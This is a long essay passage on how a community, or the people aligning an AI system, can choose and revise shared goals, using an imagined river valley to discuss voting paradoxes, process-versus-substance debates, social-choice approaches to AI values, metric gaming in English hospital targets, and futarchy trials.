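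To do this, people need standards of what is tolerable. Vickers thought these were part of what he called an appreciative system. *TB872*, a set of notes on systems thinking, quotes his description of it as consisting largely of "categories for classifying and criteria for valuing experience". The categories and criteria affect each other. If residents start to classify the spring flood as part of the river's natural cycle, they may stop counting it as damage. Vickers called the system's state at any one time its current setting, and thought people keep changing this setting by talking to each other and making judgements.

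Vickers expected less from feedback than Deutsch did. When events turn out badly, he wrote, feedback is "often no more informative than the return of an undelivered letter". The sender learns that the letter didn't arrive, but not whether the address was wrong or the recipient had moved. Popper's voters send much the same kind of message when they dismiss a government. Vickers thought people relied more on imagining and comparing possible futures than on feedback.

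Vickers replaces a fixed goal with acceptability, but like Dewey he has trouble telling learning from getting used to things. Suppose the residents will accept a river up to 5% lower than the one they are used to, and get used to each new level within ten years. After ten 5% reductions, the river would be at 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of its original level. The residents would never have accepted a 40% cut at the start, even though each reduction met the standard they held at the time. Vickers wanted policymakers to watch for thresholds beyond which a system changes drastically and often irreversibly. That would help if the fish were about to die out, but not if the river was gradually becoming duller.

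Vickers might reply that people can notice the drift and object to it. Ing's *Moral character in human systems (Geoffrey Vickers)* relays an account in which Vickers differed from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson by insisting that human systems have a moral character of their own. This is a good reply, but anyone who objects is relying on a standard that hasn't drifted, such as an old photograph of the river and the belief that it was better then.

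### Does every change of target need another target?

These replies can be put more formally. Let *G*₁ be this year's target set and *G*₂ next year's. In ordinary feedback, the authority uses results to change what it does and leaves *G*₁ alone. To revise the target as well, it needs a rule *F* that takes the old target and the results and gives a new target:

*G*₂ = *F*(*G*₁, results)

For example, *F* might be "If more than a third of residents say the river is too low two years running, raise the minimum level by 5 centimetres." The authority could follow this rule without knowing what the river is for. But residents could ask why the threshold is a third, and why the rule never lowers the minimum. To answer, the authority would have to say what makes one rule for changing targets better than another. If a committee can change *F*, residents can ask the same about the committee's rule.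 In *Political Self-Awareness, Autonomy, and Sovereignty*, Deutsch noticed a similar series in how a government monitors itself, with messages about the outside world, then messages about those messages, "up to any level of regress".

Ashby stopped the series at survival, Deutsch at the capacity to keep seeking purposes, and Vickers at what people find acceptable. Each moved the target up a level. A higher-level target may be easier to agree on, but it settles fewer of the questions the residents disagree about.

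However, it doesn't follow that there must be one final target. Every revision may need some standard, but different revisions can use different standards, just as everyone has a mother but no one is the mother of everyone. The residents could lower their target for wheat because irrigation was harming their health, and years later decide that they had worried too much about health and too little about keeping young people in the valley. The philosopher Otto Neurath compared this kind of revision to sailors rebuilding their ship at sea, who can replace any plank as long as they stand on the others.

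This answers the claim that a society must settle its ultimate purpose before feedback can start, but it doesn't show that feedback can supply standards to people who have none. A target can change without any standard, as the homeostat's settings did when a switch moved, but then nobody has grounds for calling the change a correction. The sailors also have to agree on which planks are rotten. If the farmers want to replace the planks the anglers are standing on, knowing that they can rebuild the ship gradually won't help them decide where to begin.

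### People inside the loop

Unlike Jonas's torpedo, a society has parts with purposes of their own. When the gauge reads 45 centimetres, the authority can't tell whether anything is wrong until somebody gives it a target. But an angler who writes that the fish are dying supplies a target along with the information. The authority can start from hundreds of such letters without first working out what the valley as a whole is for. Wiener cared about this kind of message, and in the first edition of his book he protested against organisations in which all the orders come from above and none return.

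So Jonas's argument doesn't show that a society needs a purpose laid down in advance. The residents already have many purposes. The authority can learn what they are from feedback, and the residents can learn where they conflict. But feedback can't turn them into one instruction for the gates. If 60 farmers write to ask the authority to close the gates and 40 anglers write to ask it to open them, the farmers win when each letter counts equally. The anglers might win if the authority gives more weight to a permanent loss of fish than to one poor harvest. The authority has to choose how to combine the letters, and it can't get that rule from the letters because farmers and anglers will want different ones.

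Some of the people affected will never write. Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that people alive today have duties to future generations, who have no way to press their claims. If the authority keeps the river low for fifty years, future people who would have liked to fish in it can't complain early enough to change the decision.

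## Whether a procedure can be specified without taking sides on values

The valley's authority could let the residents vote on how to combine their letters. But somebody would have to decide how to count that vote, and the farmers and the anglers would disagree about that too. They need a rule that both sides can accept because it doesn't favour either side's idea of what a river is for. May's theorem seems to supply one, but it applies only after an authority has drawn up the list of voters and written a yes-or-no question.

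### Four choices before the first vote

*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum 2020) lists three things that the designer of any collective decision has to settle: standing (who counts), measurement (how to find out what they think) and aggregation (how to combine the answers). Many of its examples come from elections. Designers also have to settle which questions the group may decide.

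Suppose 100 adults live in the valley. A town downstream drinks from the river, so perhaps its people should vote too. Children will live with the result longest, and about a quarter of the world's people are under 15, but elections routinely leave them out. Some writers would also give standing to future generations, animals or ecosystems. If the river's fish counted, somebody would have to vote for them, and choosing that person is a further decision. Whether the authority includes the fish or leaves them out, it takes a side in the residents' disagreement about whether rivers exist for people. It can't settle who should vote by holding a vote, because it would first have to decide who takes part, as in Waldron's case of men voting on votes for women.

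The authority must also decide what goes on the ballot. It could rule out any plan that floods people's homes. That would protect the villagers whatever the majority wants, but a farmer might complain that it puts homes above food. If the authority rules nothing out, the villagers' homes depend on how their neighbours vote, much like the day of worship in Cohen's example. The authority has no middle option, because a plan that floods homes is either on the ballot or not.

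The authority then needs to find out what people want. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. If a self-driving car learned her values by watching her drive, it would speed, but if it asked her how she thinks she should drive, it would save energy. The authority faces the same choice between watching and asking when a resident says the river should be fuller but waters her lawn every day.

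How researchers measure people's values can greatly affect what they find. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people value the future, which found yearly discount rates from −6% to infinity. A discount rate is how much less people value a benefit for each year they have to wait for it. At −6%, a healthy river 50 years from now counts about 22 times as much as a healthy river today (1/0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 22). At an infinite rate, the future river counts for nothing. Part of this range arises because some studies asked about money and others about health, but Baum thinks much of it comes from how researchers measured the rates.

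Finally, the authority has to combine the answers. Suppose 45 residents want a dam and 55 don't. A simple count goes against the dam. But the authority might divide the valley into five districts of 20 people, each electing one council member. If the dam's supporters live in three of the districts, 15 in each, they will elect three of the five members and get their dam. Most people would probably call the simple count fairer. With three options, though, it isn't obvious what a simple count would be.

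### One set of ballots, three winners

Suppose the residents are choosing whether to manage the river mainly for farming, mainly for electricity, or as a wild river. They rank the options like this:

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Farming | Wild river | Electricity |
| 35 | Electricity | Wild river | Farming |
| 25 | Wild river | Electricity | Farming |

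Under plurality voting, the option with the most first choices wins. That is farming, with 40.

A runoff drops the option with the fewest first-choice votes and counts again. This eliminates the wild river, and its 25 supporters' votes go to their second choice, electricity, which then beats farming 60 to 40.

Pairwise majority voting compares the options two at a time. The wild river beats farming by 60 to 40, because everyone who put electricity first prefers a wild river to farming. It also beats electricity by 65 to 35, so it wins.

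Nobody has cheated or changed their mind, and all three rules treat the residents alike. They also treat the options alike, so the authority can't use neutrality in May's sense to choose among them.

Choosing a voting rule requires a view about what makes a collective decision good. Plurality voting favors an option that many people like best, even if everyone else dislikes it. In the valley, for example, 60 residents rank farming last. Under pairwise voting, an option can win with few first choices if most people prefer it to each of its rivals. A runoff requires some of both kinds of support. People can reasonably disagree about these aims, and in the valley each rule also happens to suit a different group.

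The residents could choose a rule before anyone knows the rankings. This is good practice because it makes it harder for people to pick the rule that helps their own side. But they would still have to decide whether devoted support should count for more than broad acceptance. And in a small valley, most people could guess that the wild river would be a common second choice.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about whether a better rule could avoid such problems. He considered rules that take everyone's ranking of three or more options and produce a single ranking for the group, with ties allowed. He asked for the following:

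- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings. Its result is always consistent, so if the group ranks wild above farming and farming above electricity, it also ranks wild above electricity.
- **Unanimity.** If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The group's order of two options depends only on how each person orders those two. What people think of electricity can't affect whether farming comes above the wild river.
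- **No dictator.** There is no one person whose preferences always become the group's, whatever everyone else wants.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all of these conditions when there are at least two voters, and a finite number of them.

A simpler version shows where the trouble comes from. Take three residents, and suppose the rule treats residents alike and options alike. By independence, the rule can then order two options only by how many people prefer each. So it has to treat every 2–1 split in the same way. Suppose the residents vote as follows:

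| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Farming | Wild river | Electricity |
| Bill | Wild river | Electricity | Farming |
| Carol | Electricity | Farming | Wild river |

If two votes beat one, farming beats the wild river, the wild river beats electricity, and electricity beats farming. These results form a circle, so they can't rank the three options. A rule under which one vote beat two would produce the same circle in reverse. Condorcet described this problem in 1785, and whoever controls the order of the votes can exploit it. For example, someone who wants farming to win can hold the vote between the wild river and electricity first, then put the winner up against farming.

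The only other possibility, calling every 2–1 split a tie, breaks unanimity. Suppose Bill keeps his ranking, but Ann ranks the wild river first, then farming, then electricity, and Carol ranks farming first, then the wild river, then electricity. The wild river ties with farming, and farming ties with electricity, so a consistent group must be indifferent between the wild river and electricity, even though all three residents prefer the wild river.

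Arrow's own result is stronger, because he didn't assume the rule treats residents or options alike. Giving landowners extra votes wouldn't help unless one of them had enough votes to decide everything.

None of the valley's voting rules has every property a reasonable person would want. Plurality voting puts farming first and the wild river last, but if electricity dropped out, the wild river would beat farming by 60 to 40. Nobody would have changed their mind about those two, so plurality voting breaks independence. The runoff breaks it too. Pairwise voting meets independence but produces a cycle on ballots like Ann, Bill and Carol's. Anyone defending a rule therefore has to say which property they are prepared to lose, and that usually takes a judgement about what matters in a group decision.

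Not every result is arbitrary. Pairwise voting gives the 100 residents a consistent ranking, with the wild river first, electricity second and farming third. With three options, a circle like Ann, Bill and Carol's can't arise if there is some option that nobody ranks last, and nobody in the valley ranks the wild river last. A community that knows its members' views follow a pattern like this can drop Arrow's first condition, relying mainly on a factual assumption about those views.

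The theorem also covers only rules that use rankings. If the authority asked how strongly people felt and added up their scores, Arrow's result would no longer apply, but the authority would have to assume that one person's seven out of ten means the same as another's. Baum notes a further difficulty with people who hold something sacred. One person may think nothing could justify polluting a river, and another that nothing could justify limiting a basic freedom. If the authority treats both views as infinitely strong, adding them up can't settle the matter, and if it caps the scores at ten, it misrepresents what both people believe. Like May, Arrow took the voters and the options as given, so his theorem has no bearing on who should vote or what they may decide.

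### Ely's attempt to leave values to politics

American lawyers have argued for decades about whether judges can protect a democratic process without taking sides. Judges can strike down laws under phrases as vague as "equal protection", and critics ask why unelected people should overrule elected ones on questions of value. In *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), the legal scholar John Hart Ely answered that they mostly shouldn't. He mocked judges who would rely on moral philosophy, imagining a ruling that went, "We like Rawls, you like Nozick. We win, 6-3." He wanted judges to leave values to politics and step in only when the process breaks down, either because people in power stop voters from replacing them or because a majority's representatives disadvantage a minority out of hostility or prejudice.

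Judges who followed Ely would protect the villagers' votes and take no position on the dam. This division of labour is attractive if they can keep to it.

Laurence Tribe replied in the same year, in *The Puzzling Persistence of Process-Based Constitutional Theories*, that a procedure can't be specified without taking sides on values. To decide who must have a vote or a hearing, judges need a theory of substantive rights that explains which interests deserve that protection and why. A right to a hearing before the government takes your home, for instance, reflects a view about the respect governments owe people.

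Brest, in *The Substance of Process*, tested Ely's account of prejudice against the cases of burglars and gay people, two groups that faced widespread hostility. Ely thought laws against burglary were plainly acceptable because they protect people's homes. He also thought judges had to accept a law against gay sex if legislators sincerely believed gay sex was immoral. Brest pointed out that racists had also defended bans on interracial marriage on moral grounds, and that people find it easy to call a group immoral when they feel threatened by it. Judges who accept every sincere moral belief will let through much of the prejudice they are looking for, but to accept only some they must judge between moral beliefs, which Ely said they shouldn't do.

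Brest added that people can restate many disputes about values as complaints about process. Most legislators didn't smoke marijuana, and many were hostile to people who did, so a marijuana smoker could claim to be the victim of a prejudiced process.

Brest's argument is convincing about prejudice, but he set aside the other half of Ely's theory. A judge can stop a governing party from closing polling stations in its opponents' towns without having a view on either party's policies. The judge must believe that people should be able to vote their rulers out, but both parties may share that belief. Ely's division of labour works best in cases like this, where a procedure already exists and someone is breaking it.

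Dorf (2005), in *The Coherentism of Democracy and Distrust*, asked why judges should put democratic participation first. Ely had pointed out that most of the Constitution is about offices and elections. Dorf replied that many of its provisions, such as having two legislative chambers and making amendments difficult, seem designed to frustrate majorities. Ely also appealed to Americans' long attachment to democracy. But the majority's belief in majority rule is no better a reason to obey the majority than a dictator's belief in dictatorship is to obey the dictator.

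Disagreement about values doesn't make majority rule the default. People could instead let the best educated or the least powerful decide. Ely favoured democracy on utilitarian grounds, but left those grounds out of his book's argument. Dorf thinks Ely had to leave them out, because a judge who says "I like Bentham" has no better claim to overrule a legislature than one who says "I like Rawls".

Dorf proposes a more modest argument for Ely. Someone who prefers baroque music can still accept that an orchestra should play Mahler in the romantic style, because that style suits Mahler. Likewise, someone who would prefer a benevolent dictator can accept that the US Constitution makes most sense as a charter for democracy, given its text and what Americans expect of it. Ely would then need to show only that his approach makes the best sense of American practice, including what judges are good at,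 not that democracy is best.

This may save Ely's argument, but it gives up neutrality, because the argument then works only where people already value democracy. Dorf acknowledges the danger of relying on existing convictions. Racial segregation and the exclusion of women from most jobs both fitted well with the convictions of Americans in 1900. If the valley's landowners had always settled water disputes among themselves, an argument from existing practice might favour leaving everyone else out.

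Ely also thought an ideal constitution would entrench no substantive values. His example was the ban on alcohol, which Americans put into their Constitution in 1919 and removed in 1933. Dorf answers that by this reasoning the constitutional ban on slavery was a mistake too. He thinks people who remember past errors will entrench fewer values, and only those they are surest of.

Frank Michelman, another legal theorist, wrote about Tribe's argument in *The Not So Puzzling Persistence of the Futile Search* (2007). First Things' *Legal Theories Nobody Believes* summarises an argument by Michelman that makes the problem worse for proceduralists. He thought laws should earn people's respect as well as force them to obey. In a diverse society, this respect can't depend on agreement about what laws should require or how to make them, because people disagree about both. Tribe argued that procedures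 rest on values. If Michelman is right, citizens also dispute the procedures themselves, so their respect for the law has to come from something else.

Even so, whether a theory is procedural or substantive may matter less in practice than this debate suggests. Boston Review's *Between Facts and Norms* observes that the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, a proceduralist, could accept courts much like the American ones, and that Dworkin's more substantive view doesn't require them.

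### The same dispute about AI

People who want to give AI systems good values face the same choice Ely did. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, proposes that they look for fair processes for choosing those values instead of trying to identify the true moral theory. He doubts that any existing theory is the whole truth, since each either has implications that nearly everyone finds wrong or leaves too much open. Even someone who had found the true theory probably couldn't persuade everyone else by evidence and reason, so building it into a powerful technology would mean imposing it on people who reject it.

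Gabriel considers three kinds of process. The first is to find principles that people already accept for different reasons, such as human rights. The second, based on an idea from Rawls, is to choose principles without knowing who you will be or what you will believe. The third is to combine people's actual views, by calculation or by discussion and voting.

All of these start from the idea that people are free and equal, which Gabriel states openly. He also accepts that rights not to suffer violence, which nearly everyone supports, don't tell an AI system what to aim for. Rights to goods such as health care would give it more guidance, but fewer people agree on them. For a vote, somebody has to decide whether to represent individuals or states. Gabriel concedes that the paradoxes of voting may recur here and could lead to a regress.

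He also wants the process to cope with widespread moral error, since earlier societies accepted serious injustices and ours may too. This is wise, but it is hard to reconcile with setting aside the question of moral truth. If a fair process could endorse an injustice, its result would be wrong by some standard, and people need at least a rough idea of that standard to guard against such results.

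Baum's paper was accepted by a journal in 2017 and predates Gabriel's, which cites it. It mainly criticizes a 2004 proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted a superintelligent AI to work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. One of his reasons was that programmers don't deserve a bigger vote than anyone else. Baum objects that humanity has no single view for a machine to find. It has many, depending on whose values count, how the machine measures them and how it combines them. Programmers can't leave these questions to the AI, because the AI needs the answers before it can start.

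The choice of whose values count can matter a great deal. A robot that manages livestock and learns its values only from people might continue the cruelty of factory farms. If it also gave weight to what the animals want, it might treat them better or, in the extreme case, set them free. If AI systems' values counted too, someone could copy the systems until they outnumbered human voters.

Baum concludes that his argument strengthens the case for programming a particular ethical view directly, but it does so only a little. A programmer who gives a vote to everyone over 16 has taken a side about children, but the voters can still influence what the machine does. If the programmer instead told the machine to make ecosystems as healthy as possible, he would be taking a side about nearly everything, and voters would have no such influence.

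*A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel 2025) presents a later version of the fair-process view, which Gabriel developed with the philosopher Geoffrey Keeling. He criticises two popular targets for AI, following people's intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", because they give too little guidance when several people are involved and don't adequately address the need to justify an AI system's actions to everyone affected. He argues that the right target is whatever principles a fair process produces. This version is more open about its moral basis, which is that people are entitled to a justification. Waldron's reason for majority voting was similarly moral, since he based it on respect for persons.

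*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, by Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, also supports Seth Baum's side of the argument. It observes that attempts to align AI with human values tend to rely, often implicitly, on combining many people's views. For example, a company that averages hired raters' scores for a model's answers has decided whose views count and how to combine them, perhaps without noticing. Some AI companies have since invited the public to comment on their models' principles, which widens the group, but the companies still have to make these choices.

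People can also change the values that go into the process. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) warns that someone could bias an AI system by manipulating the society it learns from. According to a summary by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), the paper includes methods as extreme as genocide, and argues that people need ethics to tell good manipulation from bad. In the valley, the power company might advertise heavily before a survey, while the school teaches children about river ecology, and both could change the result. An authority that wanted to discount only one of them would need a reason beyond its having changed people's minds, since that would apply equally to both.

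### Are a procedure's values fewer, or less disputed?

Defenders of procedure can give up the claim to complete neutrality and still have a useful position. They can say that a procedure relies on fewer values than a full account of the good life, or on values that fewer people dispute.

It is hard to count precisely how many values a procedure relies on. May listed four conditions for majority rule, but two of them could be combined as "Treat everyone and everything alike" and counted as one value. The list also tends to grow. Cohen begins with the right to vote and argues that it is worth little if people can't speak and organise, because silencing their views is like taking away their votes. The reason for letting them speak is fairness, which also seems to require that everyone has some real chance of influence. That could mean public schooling, a minimum income or limits on political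 spending. He quotes a Massachusetts court, which held that the state must educate all its children partly so that they can take part as free citizens. A supporter of bare majority voting can refuse to go this far, but will need a reason for stopping at any particular step.

The claim about dispute is more promising because people can check it by comparing support for equally specific proposals. Almost everybody supports "fair procedures", just as almost everybody supports "human welfare". Gabriel cites a study of 84 documents on AI ethics that converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but differed substantially over what the principles meant and how to apply them. So a researcher shouldn't compare support for a fair vote with support for a 60-metre dam. It would be better to compare support for one complete voting system, including who votes, on what and how the votes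 are counted, with support for an equally definite rule such as "Never flood an occupied home."

Procedures may well be more controversial than some substantive commitments. Americans and Europeans argued for generations about whether women should vote, while hardly anyone has defended famine. The ban on slavery is also substantive, and today it is surely less controversial than proportional representation. The amount of dispute seems to vary from item to item among both procedural and substantive commitments. That fits Cohen's view that agreeing on a fair process is no easier, morally speaking, than agreeing on some other things. It also suggests that people should build on whatever they agree about, of either kind.

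Procedures do have one advantage, which is that people can reuse them. A resident who loses the vote on the river may win the next one, on the school or the road, so she can support a voting rule without knowing whether it will help her overall. For the same reason, a researcher should ask people whether they accept a rule both before and after they lose under it. Gabriel also wants people to go on endorsing principles once they have seen them in practice. Reusability is less of an advantage for a decision like flooding the gorge, which happens once, and for people like the villagers, who may expect to lose every time.

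The authority can also test how much its choice of procedure matters for a particular decision by counting the same ballots under every rule that has serious supporters, then adding or removing the groups whose standing people dispute. With the original 100 voters, the three rules gave three different winners, so choosing the rule meant choosing the result. But suppose 20 people from the town downstream also vote, and they all rank the wild river first, electricity second and farming third. The wild river now has 45 first choices, against 40 for farming and 35 for electricity, so it wins under plurality. In a runoff, electricity drops out and the wild river beats farming by 80 to 40. The wild river also wins the pairwise votes, so all three rules give the same winner. The residents could then stop arguing about how to count the ballots, but they would have to settle whether people downstream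 should have a vote.

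## What happens when a measure stands in for a value

Suppose the residents agree on who can vote and how to count the ballots, and the wild river wins. The authority's staff now have to keep the river wild, and they might check this by counting the salmon that swim upstream each autumn. The count is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of a value that is hard to define or measure. In most years, more salmon probably means a wilder river. But if the manager loses her job whenever the count falls, she could raise it by opening a hatchery and releasing 10,000 young salmon, which would not make the river any wilder.

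### Gaming and selection

The British economist Charles Goodhart noticed this kind of problem when governments tried to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's measured is what matters*, quote his law that a statistical pattern usually breaks down "once pressure is placed on it for control purposes". In the 1970s, the American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a similar law: the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more others will be tempted to corrupt it, and the more it will distort whatever it was meant to monitor. In the valley, Goodhart's law covers the salmon count losing its connection with wildness, and Campbell's also covers the risk that the hatchery fish will crowd out the wild ones.

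Both laws describe gaming, where people change what they do because of the measure. But a proxy can also mislead when everyone is honest and nobody changes their behavior, because the option with the best score tends to be one whose score is too high by chance.

Suppose consultants score 1,000 plans for the river. Each score is the plan's true value *v* plus an error *e*. The two are independent and follow the same bell curve, with a mean of zero. If a plan scores 4, *v* and *e* each account for half of that on average, so the plan's expected true value is 2. More generally, the expected true value is the score multiplied by var(*v*) / (var(*v*) + var(*e*)). If the errors had three times the variance of the true values, the same plan's expected true value would be 1.

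The authority should still choose the plan with the highest score, but it should expect the plan's true value to be lower than its score. This advice depends on the errors following a bell curve. If one of the 1,000 reports contains a typing error that adds 100 points, the authority will choose that plan, whose expected true value is 0. An authority that had looked at only ten plans would probably not have come across that report and would have chosen a better plan.

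The authority can correct for selection by discounting high scores, but only if it knows how large the errors are. It can check a forecast of the wheat harvest against the harvest. It can also ask several consultants to score the same plan and see how much their scores differ. But comparing scores won't reveal errors the consultants all share, such as forgetting that anyone cares about the gorge. To find those, somebody needs some idea of the plan's true value that doesn't come from the scores.

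A single measure can be both noisy and gamed. Bevan and Hood put death rates from surgery at about 2%. If equally skilled surgeons each perform 100 operations of average risk, about 13% of them will have no deaths and about 14% will have four or more, purely by luck. A hospital that hired the surgeons with no deaths would be selecting on noise. There is also anecdotal evidence that when officials publish these rates, some surgeons game them by avoiding high-risk patients, who often stand to gain the most from an operation.

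### Waiting times in English hospitals

In the early 2000s, the government put a lot of pressure on the English health service to improve a few measures, a policy people called "targets and terror". In 2000, patients could wait well over a year for a non-emergency operation. The government set a maximum of 18 months, to be met by March 2001, and then lowered it in steps to six months by the end of 2005. It published each hospital's results. Managers who missed the targets could lose their jobs, while successful ones got more freedom to run their hospitals.

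Scotland shared England's health policy until 1999, when it got control of its own health service. It kept a maximum wait of 12 months but, unlike England, didn't publish hospitals' results or punish their managers. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, used this difference as a natural experiment, comparing how waits changed in the two countries between the late 1990s and 2004 so that anything affecting both equally would cancel out.

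They found that the targets cut the average wait by 13 days. The longest waits fell most, by 55 days at the 90th percentile (the wait that only a tenth of patients exceeded). Their earlier paper, *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2007), found that the share of people on the list who had waited over six months fell by about 20% relative to Scotland, and the share who had waited a year or more fell by about 60%.

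These figures rest on the assumption that, without the policy, waits in England would have changed as Scotland's did. That is reasonable, because the two countries had similar trends before the policy, and waits in Wales and Northern Ireland later followed much the same path as Scotland's. Allowing for the general trend, the average wait rose by about 12 days in Scotland and hardly changed in England. So English patients waited 13 days less than they would have if their waits had grown as Scotland's did, not 13 days less than before.

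Propper and colleagues found little sign that hospitals had cut waits by neglecting other work. Planned operations and other non-emergency admissions rose by 11% relative to Scotland. Emergency admissions didn't fall, and hospitals didn't send patients home sooner. The share of patients who died within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, from an average of about 1.7%.

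But managers did manipulate the lists. The targets covered only patients on an "active" list. A hospital could remove patients from the lists altogether, or suspend those who were unfit for surgery or couldn't come on the date offered, and the time they spent suspended didn't count. Propper and colleagues compared English hospitals by how many patients were about to breach the target. A hospital under heavy pressure admitted about 400 more patients a quarter than one under light pressure, but it also suspended about 70 more and removed about 180 more. Propper and colleagues concluded that the extra suspensions and removals were either better management of the lists or too rare to affect patients' overall health. However, the death rates they used covered only treated patients. Some of those who came off the lists may never have had treatment, and the death rates would not show what happened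 to them.

### What the targets distorted

Bevan and Hood looked at a wider set of targets and found more gaming. One target required ambulances to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Before the government made this a key part of each ambulance service's public rating, some services managed only 40%. Afterwards even the worst managed nearly 70%. But inspectors found that a third of services had "corrected" some of their times. In an accurate record, the number of calls should decline fairly smoothly as response times get longer. Some services instead had a spike at eight minutes and hardly any calls just after it. Services also defined "life-threatening" differently, and put from under 10% to over 50% of their emergency calls in that category.

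Another target was that patients should spend less than four hours in an emergency department. The share who stayed longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. Some hospitals achieved this partly by bringing in extra staff and cancelling operations while officials were measuring. Others kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of coming in, so those ambulances couldn't answer other calls. In 2004–05, hospitals reported meeting the four-hour limit for 96% of patients, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had been seen in that time.

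In the worst case that Bevan and Hood report, an eye department met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

A government that sees every target met therefore can't tell whether care improved everywhere or only where officials were measuring it. Staff may also have met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or falsified the figures. Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the improvement was real, because nobody regularly audited the data. Propper and colleagues later provided some of the missing evidence for waiting lists, and their results make it unlikely that most of the improvement there was illusory.

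The policy also had an advantage that the valley's authority would lack. Propper and colleagues suggest that it worked partly because most people already thought long waits were a problem, which gave staff a common mission. Because everyone knew that the government wanted people to get treatment sooner, they could also see that leaving patients in an ambulance outside was cheating. The valley's residents couldn't judge the salmon hatchery so easily, because those who want a wild river would call it cheating, while an angler who just wants to catch fish might approve.

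Bevan and Hood's remedies also rely on people noticing such things. They suggest auditing the data, keeping hospitals uncertain about exactly what inspectors will check, and having inspectors visit at random. At a hospital in Bristol where many children died after heart surgery in the 1990s, staff were distressed by what was happening, and a visitor might have learned this from them when the statistics alone showed nothing. Inspectors must still be able to recognize good care during these visits.

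### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

If people will always try to profit from a measure, a government might arrange things so that they profit by predicting it correctly. The American economist Robin Hanson proposed a system of this kind called futarchy, with the slogan "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". It would work roughly as follows:

1. Voters elect representatives, who define a measure of national welfare and have officials calculate it regularly.
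2. Somebody proposes a policy, such as building the dam.
3. Two markets open. In each, people trade an asset that pays out according to the measure on some later date. Trades in the first market count only if the government adopts the policy, and trades in the second count only if it doesn't.
4. If the price is clearly higher in the first market, the government adopts the policy.
5. Everyone who traded in the other market gets their money back. When the date comes, officials calculate the measure and the remaining assets pay out.

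Suppose the valley has a welfare index and each asset pays $1 per index point in ten years. The asset trades at $65 in the dam market and $60 in the no-dam market, so the authority builds the dam. If the index turns out to be 68, someone who bought at $65 makes $3. People who know something about silt or electricity prices can therefore make money by trading on what they know, which moves the price towards the index's eventual value.

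This could be a good way to settle disputes about facts, but it moves the dispute about values into step 1. Suppose the index is a weighted average of two scores, one for income and one for the state of nature. All the traders expect that with the dam, income will score 80 and nature 30, and that without it both will score 60. If *w* is the weight on income, the index will be 80*w* + 30(1 − *w*) = 30 + 50*w* with the dam and 60 without it. The index is higher with the dam only if *w* is more than 0.6. The traders agree about what will happen to the valley, so whoever sets the weight decides whether to build the dam.

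Representatives would have to set that weight by voting, and would face the same choices about standing and counting as any other voters. If they omitted the villagers' right to vote from the index, a policy that took away that right would lose no points for it. They would also have to decide whether bets pay out by today's formula or by the one in force in ten years. Today's formula would tie the bets to values that residents may have given up by then. If they chose the later one, traders would be predicting what residents will come to value, and a dam could score well because people had got used to it.

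### Optimism's trial

Optimism, an organisation that runs a group of linked blockchain networks, tested parts of futarchy in 2025. Its *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* describes a contest in which forecasters and the committee that normally awards Optimism's grants each chose five projects from the same list of 22. The measure was how much the dollar value of assets deposited in a project would grow over 84 days. Each winning project received 100,000 of Optimism's tokens.

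The organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots, which left 430 forecasters. They traded with play money, though the most successful could win real tokens. Two of their five choices matched the committee's. The forecasters' five projects grew by about $32.5 million more in total than the committee's five, mostly because of one project that the committee had placed sixth, one point short of its top five. The forecasters also picked the worst performer of the projects either group chose. Because the two lists differed by only three projects, the result is weak evidence that forecasters choose better than a committee.

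The forecasts were far too high. They predicted about $239 million of growth in total for the five winners, and a commenter put the actual growth at about $31 million. Picking the highest of 22 noisy forecasts would produce some disappointment, as with the consultants' plans, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the forecasts were too high for every project. Forecasters also had nothing to lose by being wrong, Optimism suggests, and some may have been trying to win a grant for a favourite project.

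The forecasters' first choice, Rocket Pool, finished with no deposits under the measure's official definition. People seem to have been confused about whether the measure counted assets in Rocket Pool itself or Rocket Pool's own tokens held elsewhere. Even the right measure might have been a poor guide to the grants' effects, because a project's dollar value can rise when the price of its assets does.

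Optimism expected the cryptocurrency exchange Uniswap to run a follow-up trial with a revised question that was not limited to play money. *Resolving the Filecoin RetroPGF Round 2 Prediction Markets* describes another experiment as futarchy, but its forecasters predicted which projects would get the most and least money in a funding round. Such markets can show whether people can predict a committee's decisions, but they don't test whether those decisions are good.

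### Why conditional prices can mislead

Even if traders forecast perfectly, a price in the dam market shows only what they expect the index to be *if the authority builds the dam*. That can differ from what the dam would cause.

Suppose the dam would always lower the index by 2 points. Without it, the index will be 70 if the economy does well and 50 if it does badly. The traders know that the authority can afford the dam only if the economy does well, and that it will build the dam in that case. So the asset trades at $68 in the dam market and $50 in the no-dam market. An authority that took the difference as the dam's effect would conclude that the dam raises the index by 18 points, when it actually lowers it by 2.

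A defender of futarchy can reply that the authority should decide by the prices alone, as soon as trading ends, so that its decision depends only on what the traders already know. It could also decide a few proposals by lottery and pay out only on those, since a lottery has no connection with the economy. But then it would sometimes have to adopt a policy that traders expected to do harm. That might be acceptable for small grants, but few residents would agree to flood the gorge because of a lottery.

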